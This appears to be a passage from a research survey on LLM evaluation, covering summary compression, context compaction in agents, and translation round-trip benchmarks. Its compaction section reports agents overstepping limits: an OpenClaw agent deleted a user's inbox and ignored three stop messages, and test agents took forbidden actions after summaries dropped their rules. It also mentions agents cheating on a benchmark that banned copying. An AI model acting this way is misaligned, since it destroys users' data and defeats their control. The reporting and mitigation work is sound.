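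A tester can check whether errors come from the summary or from the model reading it by giving each model's summaries to every other model. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, using text that models had shortened after being told to ignore human readability. The shortened texts were dense strings of symbols, abbreviations and words from several languages. The table gives accuracy in percent on 214 questions about long documents.

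| Reader | Full text | Written by GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 94.4 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 69.6 |

Changing the writer moves accuracy by 16 to 22 points for a given reader, while changing the reader moves it by at most 10 points for a given writer. So most of the variation comes from what the writer left out or made hard to find. Some of it comes from length, since GPT removed about 75% of the text in a related test and Gemini removed more than 95%.

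In a smaller comparison, people did worse on the dense text than on the original, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. As with the covered objects in LAION-C, human accuracy understated how much information the input contained. Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger compression often made the readers reason for longer, similar to how shortened questions led to longer replies in *CAVEWOMAN*.

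### Agents that work from summaries of their own history

An agent on a long task eventually fills its context window, the amount of text its model can read at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary. The software may keep the full record, but information left out of the summary no longer reaches the model, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

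In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested compaction on long coding and research tasks. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not differ measurably between compaction after 160,000 tokens and compaction after 380,000. Both agents had saved their work in files and could reread it. On a test of replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction.

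The rules for the task were more likely to be lost, because they existed only in the history. One benchmark asks agents to rebuild a program but forbids them to copy the original, use the internet or base their version on the original. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth had lost 1.93, although the instructions for summarising required constraints to be kept. Opus lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Part of the rise between the first and tenth summaries may come from the mix of models, since the GPT models summarised most often and also lost the most rules.

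These figures measure what the summaries left out, but not how the omissions affected the agents' behaviour. In these runs, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the rules missing from the summaries can't explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user requirements. The next summary of the session included 81% of them. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction not to touch a folder usually leaves no trace in the code, unlike a half-built feature.

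### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the number at hundreds of emails. In an explanation that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue said that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait.

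That is her own diagnosis, but it can't fully explain what happened. Her screenshots show that she sent three more messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm telling the agent to stop, while it carried on deleting. Those messages came after the summary, so it can't have dropped them. Either they didn't reach the model in time or it failed to obey them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a controlled version of the incident with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost the rule (37%).

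When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still made deletions in 13 sessions. Besides omitting the rule, the summary in one session had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. An agent may follow that new description even when the rule is in its context.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 kinds of standing instruction into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average. To test separately whether a model reading a summary could follow the instruction, they gave it a choice between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it. With an ordinary summary, the model chose correctly about 54% of the time, little better than guessing. When they added the instruction after the summary, it chose correctly 94% to 98% of the time. This suggests that the errors came almost entirely from the summaries,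 not from the model's ability to follow the instruction.

The 17% is much lower than the 81% that Salle and colleagues found, but the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues used mostly small open models as summarisers and placed a single instruction, often unrelated to the work that followed, at the start of a very long history. Most of the requirements in the real sessions concerned the current task. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, about 90% of the instructions survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long.

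### Is the summary or the agent at fault?

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow rules after compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. The experiments included swapping summaries between agents. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked it to do something the rule forbade. Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule while the rule was fully visible. After compaction, agents took the forbidden action 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never been given a rule.

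In a closer test, one model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was added back to the same summary. The table shows the percentage of 15 attempts that broke a rule when three models acted on one another's summaries.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

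Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. The summariser's effect is well supported, since GLM's summaries led to far fewer violations whichever model acted on them. But the results don't rule out an effect of the agent. Given DeepSeek's summaries, the DeepSeek agent broke the rule almost three times as often as the Claude agent, although with only 15 attempts per cell, much of that difference could be due to chance.

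After compaction, violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of common safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, rose by only 6. Models often refuse requests that would break these norms because of their training, whether or not the rule is in their input. A test that used only familiar safety rules would therefore miss most of the problem. If a summary drops the company's ban on emailing outside lawyers and the agent then emails one, the agent has read its summary correctly, but the system as a whole has still broken a rule that should hold whatever the summary loses.

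The obvious remedy is to store such rules separately from the summary. Chen's version adds them back word for word after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and no agent then broke a rule in the main test. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and maintain a list of standing instructions, which kept more than 90% of them. That list would miss some of the rules that compaction erased in Chen's tests, because they had reached the agent through its stored memory or a tool's output.

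## What have translation and round-trip tests found?

Researchers use translation to test models in three ways. They can ask a model the same question in two languages and compare its answers. They can have a separate translator take a text into another language and back, then give the model the result instead of the original. Or they can have the model itself translate the text in both directions and score how closely the result matches the original.

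How to interpret a failure depends on whether the model being tested did the translation. If a separate translator turned "she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" by way of Turkish, a changed answer may be correct, but if the model made the round trip itself, the wrong pronoun is its error.

### Asking the same question in two languages

In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT on two tasks in English, German and Chinese. One asked whether two sentences had the same meaning. The other asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The model translated each task itself and answered both versions. On the same-meaning task, 84% of its answers stayed the same from English to German, and 76% from English to Chinese. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the English questions, and 99% of the answers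 stayed the same.

Accuracy fell only from 77% in English to 76% in German, although 16% of the answers changed. The paper's figures imply that about 8% of answers went from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the accuracy score.

Ohmer and colleagues also translated the instruction and the sentences separately. On the implication task, the model was 48% accurate in German but 65% accurate when they translated everything into English. Translating only the instruction changed 31% of its answers, while translating only the sentences changed 19%. Much of the model's apparent difficulty with German therefore came from one German instruction.

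Bad translations could also explain the changed answers. The researchers found almost no correlation between consistency and BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because swapping two names can change the answer to the same-meaning task while hardly affecting BLEU. The model's accuracy is stronger evidence. On both tasks, it did better with its own German and Chinese translations than with the human ones, which would be surprising if it had garbled the sentences. The Chinese-to-English results are less reliable because the model translated one instruction as a question about a single sentence, although the task was to compare two.

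Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, compared longer answers. They asked 12 models 150 factual questions in 30 languages and used a separate translator to put the answers into English. Another model then split each answer into claims, checking those in the translated answer against the tested model's original English answer and those in the English answer against the translated one.

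Suppose an English answer about heredity makes ten claims and the Hindi answer makes three, two of which match. The English answer supports two thirds of the Hindi claims, but the Hindi answer covers only a fifth of the English ones. The score is the harmonic mean of these two shares, 2 × 0.67 × 0.2 / (0.67 + 0.2), or about 0.31. A short, vague answer therefore can't score well just by avoiding contradictions.

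The researchers also gave the models 100 messages from people seeking emotional support. They recorded whether each reply expressed emotion, acknowledged the person's situation and asked about their feelings. The empathy score is the share of replies that matched the English reply on all three.

| Model | Facts, all languages | Facts, Romance languages | Facts, Dravidian languages | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
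| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Aya Expanse (8B) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Dravidian languages include Tamil and Telugu. The two kinds of score aren't comparable, because unrelated replies can match on three yes-or-no features by chance.

Translation errors account for only a small part of the factual gaps. When Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, the results scored between 0.86 and 0.94 against the originals. Native speakers also rated the translations of models' answers 4.26 out of 5 on average for preserving information. But neither check measures how much two English answers to the same open question would differ. The right comparison for GPT-4o's 0.68 is its score when it answers the same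 questions again in English, which would probably be below 1.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, Guo and Sasano tested six more recent models and found that performance still depended on a language's distance from English and on how much text is available in it.

Answers in different languages should sometimes differ, because the language of a question is a clue to where the user lives. A model might reasonably give different emergency numbers or legal advice in Polish and English. To test whether a model's facts, refusals or stated values depend on language, a tester should therefore state the user's country in every version. Refusals should not depend on the language, because a request that is too dangerous to answer in English is just as dangerous in Tamil.

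### What a round trip loses

In *Distinguishing lexical deviation from semantic resilience in LLM-based round-trip translation*, Kopanov and Atanasova (2026) sent 200 English passages through ten round trips each. They used Google Translate and three small language models to translate the passages through Bulgarian, Russian, Chinese or two of these in turn. They scored the results mainly with xCOMET, a neural network trained on people's judgements of translation errors. No combination of translator and route averaged more than 0.65, and they concluded that round trips fail to preserve meaning.

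However, the researchers also read some of the translations themselves and found that the scores were a poor guide to individual texts.

| Text | What changed | xCOMET score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | "Affiliates" became "subsidiaries", a narrower group | 0.817 |
| Legal | "Harassment" became "violence", and "including but not limited to" disappeared | 0.895 |
| News | Almost nothing | 0.012 |
| News | "Underestimate" became "overestimate" | 0.012 |
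| News | A "system regulating global climate" became a "global air-conditioning system" | −0.014 |

News had the lowest scores of the ten kinds of text, followed by stories and reviews, but this ranking probably exaggerates the damage to these three and understates the damage to contracts. News scored low largely because xCOMET treated formatting marks and proper names as serious errors, and it also penalised harmless rewording in stories, such as "hacked through" becoming "slicing through". Of 13 legal texts that scored above 0.72, ten contained changes with legal consequences. The average scores are more useful for comparing translators, because they ranked the four systems in the same order as the researchers' own reading.

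Counting shared words is an even worse measure. After ten round trips through Bulgarian, Google Translate kept slightly more of the original wording than GPT-5-nano, with BLEU scores of 0.454 and 0.431, but its xCOMET score was much lower, at 0.331 compared with 0.559.

Translation can also make a text sound more certain than the original. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* followed 600 BBC News articles through 12 round trips. Hedges became rarer, while words that present a claim as fact or as backed by evidence became more common. If "the drug may cause bleeding" comes back as "the drug causes bleeding", a model that becomes more confident has read its input correctly, but a test for martingale consistency would reveal the mismatch with the originals.

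Kulkarni, Latheef and colleagues, in *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty*, translated English texts into one of eight languages and back, then gave them to unchanged models that extracted findings from radiology reports or searched for relevant texts. Performance fell more for languages that the US State Department rates as harder for English speakers to learn (the absolute rank correlation was at least 0.83). Checking whether each translated report still contained its findings would show whether the model missed a finding because translation had removed it or because the wording was unfamiliar.

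### Do errors accumulate or settle?

Suppose a letter contains 100 details. Ten depend on distinctions that the other language doesn't mark, so the first round trip destroys them. Each round trip has a 1% chance of destroying each remaining detail among the other 90. The expected number left after n round trips is 90 × 0.99ⁿ.

| Round trips | Details left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 89 |
| 10 | 81 |
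| 100 | 33 |

The text loses 11 details on the first trip and about eight in total over the next nine. Two thirds of the details are gone after a hundred trips, though a tester who stops after ten might conclude that the text has nearly settled. If the chance of loss on each trip is 5% instead of 1%, only 54 details remain after ten trips.

Performance sometimes stabilises after an early fall, as in the tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, and sometimes keeps falling. Kopanov and Atanasova found that the pattern depended on the translator. With GPT-4o mini, the entire loss came on the first trip through Bulgarian, and the score was 0.639 after one trip and 0.640 after ten. Google Translate's scores stopped changing after about five trips. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost another 5% to 10% of its score between the first trip and the tenth, and GPT-5-nano lost 8% to 19%.

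Google Translate settles because it always translates the same text the same way, so once a passage comes back unchanged, it will come back unchanged every time. A language model that samples its words can keep introducing new changes. GPT-4o mini ran at a low temperature of 0.3, while Haiku and GPT-5-nano used their default settings, so the different patterns may come from the settings rather than the models. *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026) found that translations preserved meaning only at low temperatures, which supports this explanation.

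A text can keep changing over repeated round trips while its score stays the same. Suppose a translator turns the Turkish "o bir doktor" back into "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor" at random. The pronoun may change on each trip, but it is right half the time after one trip and half the time after ten, because the first trip removes all information about the doctor's sex.

Errors also depend on the languages and models used. Mohamed and colleagues, whose lorry driver story was garbled by repeated translation into Thai and back, found less distortion with languages that resemble English and are common in the models' training data. Distortion often increased when they added more languages or models to the chain. This fits the bound on combined errors, under which errors can grow with each step but don't have to.

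### Scoring models on their own round trips

*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) arranges round trips as a tree. The root is an English paragraph written by another model. The tested model separately translates it into French, Spanish and German, then translates each translation back into English, which gives three new English versions. It repeats this process on every new version for two more rounds. The third round produces 27 versions, and the score is their average similarity to the root.

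The tree also shows where the damage happened. In one example, a small Qwen model's French round trip shortened a paragraph from about 290 tokens to about 40, and every later version on that branch was equally poor. The German and Spanish branches stayed close to the original.

A second task uses computer programs. For example, the model rewrites a multiplication as repeated addition and then changes it back. The tester runs each version on the same 20 inputs and compares the results.

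| Model | Translation score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 97.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 96.4 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 71.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 67.5 | 60.4 |

Scores usually fell with more round trips. Between one round trip and three, the small Llama model's translation score fell by 24.6% and the largest Qwen model's by 1.9%. The larger Llama model's programming score was higher after three rounds than after two, perhaps because the model had repaired bugs it introduced earlier.

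The translation scores depend heavily on how the tester measures similarity. GPT-4o mini's 98.0 comes from a network that compares overall meaning, and the same translations score 68.0 with BLEU. The network may miss a change from "affiliates" to "subsidiaries", while BLEU gives lower scores for harmless synonyms. The choice of paragraphs also affects the scores. When a smaller model wrote them, the larger Llama model's score fell from 71.9 to 30.8, well below the smaller model's.

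Hong and colleagues define a pair of operations as reversible if an "ideal" model's second step approximately recovers the original. Even an ideal translator can't always do this, because two different texts can have the same translation, which then doesn't show which one was the original. A translator could preserve the pronoun in "she is a doctor" by adding the Turkish word for "woman" before "doctor". That would improve the round trip, but it would usually be a worse translation. A model that returned the English text unchanged at every step would get a perfect score, so the tester also has to check that the intermediate text is in the right language.

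*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) presents a harder benchmark called Lost in Translation. It sends 200 English texts along eight chains, each of which passes through four languages, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, before returning to English. A judge model compares the final text with the original and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed, grouped by how much written material is available in each chain's languages.

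| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.0 |

Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that a chain's pass rate doesn't show which language caused the failures. Each chain has five translations. If each independently had a 90% chance of preserving the text well enough, 59% of texts would pass, about Gemini's rate on the low-resource chains. The pass rate would be the same if four translations were perfect and the fifth had a 59% chance of preserving the text well enough.

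The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and users' ratings of models. This figure is based on only six versions of three models, and on simple round trips through one language at a time, not the chains. With six items, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of neighbours. The paper also states that reasoning often makes translations worse, but on the overall averages, five of the seven models tested both ways did better with reasoning.

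Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti (2026), in *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs*, add an edit before the round trip. Software often describes the same data both as classes in a program and as tables in a database. The researchers edit one description, have a model convert it into the other form and back, and check whether the edit remains and nothing else has changed. They also check whether the files still load and whether repeated runs agree.

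In tests, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3 and a Qwen3 model all handled small, routine edits reliably but struggled with edits that required reorganising the structure. GPT-5 often recognised the change but failed to apply it throughout the other description. DeepSeek often kept the meaning but sometimes produced files that wouldn't load. Gemini was the most consistent from run to run, while Qwen's results varied widely.

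These conversions also can't be reliably reversed, although they are meant to be. A program might have separate classes for doctors and nurses, both based on a class for employees. If a database stores them all in one table with a column for the job, the table alone doesn't show whether the program had three classes or one. A fair test would have to accept either answer or keep a record of the original design.

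### Did the translator or the tested model make the mistake?

When a model gives different answers in English and Turkish, the cause may be translation errors or the model's weaker Turkish. A tester can separate the two by adding a careful human translation. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly in English, 70% in machine-translated Turkish and 85% in the human translation. If the human translation is faultless, machine translation errors account for 15 points of the 20-point drop and the model's weaker Turkish for the other 5. Ohmer and colleagues compared human and model translations in this way, although they wanted the model to do its own translating so that any inconsistency would come from the model itself.

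Translated benchmarks need checking because translation errors can make a model look weak in a language. *Recovered in Translation* describes an automatic method that produced better translations of existing benchmarks into eight Eastern and Southern European languages, and reports that using these translations made model assessments more accurate. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compare the translation errors that automatic methods mark in benchmarks with those that human experts mark. If errors are marked reliably, a tester could see whether a model's wrong answers are mainly on mistranslated questions.

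When a model translates a text into another language and back, the tester has to find out which direction caused any error. A bilingual reader can check the intermediate translation. Alternatively, one separate translator can do the return translation for every model, so that differences between the final texts come mainly from the outward translations. The bilingual reader can also catch errors that the return trip repairs, such as an awkward or overly formal Turkish sentence that the model turns back into natural English.
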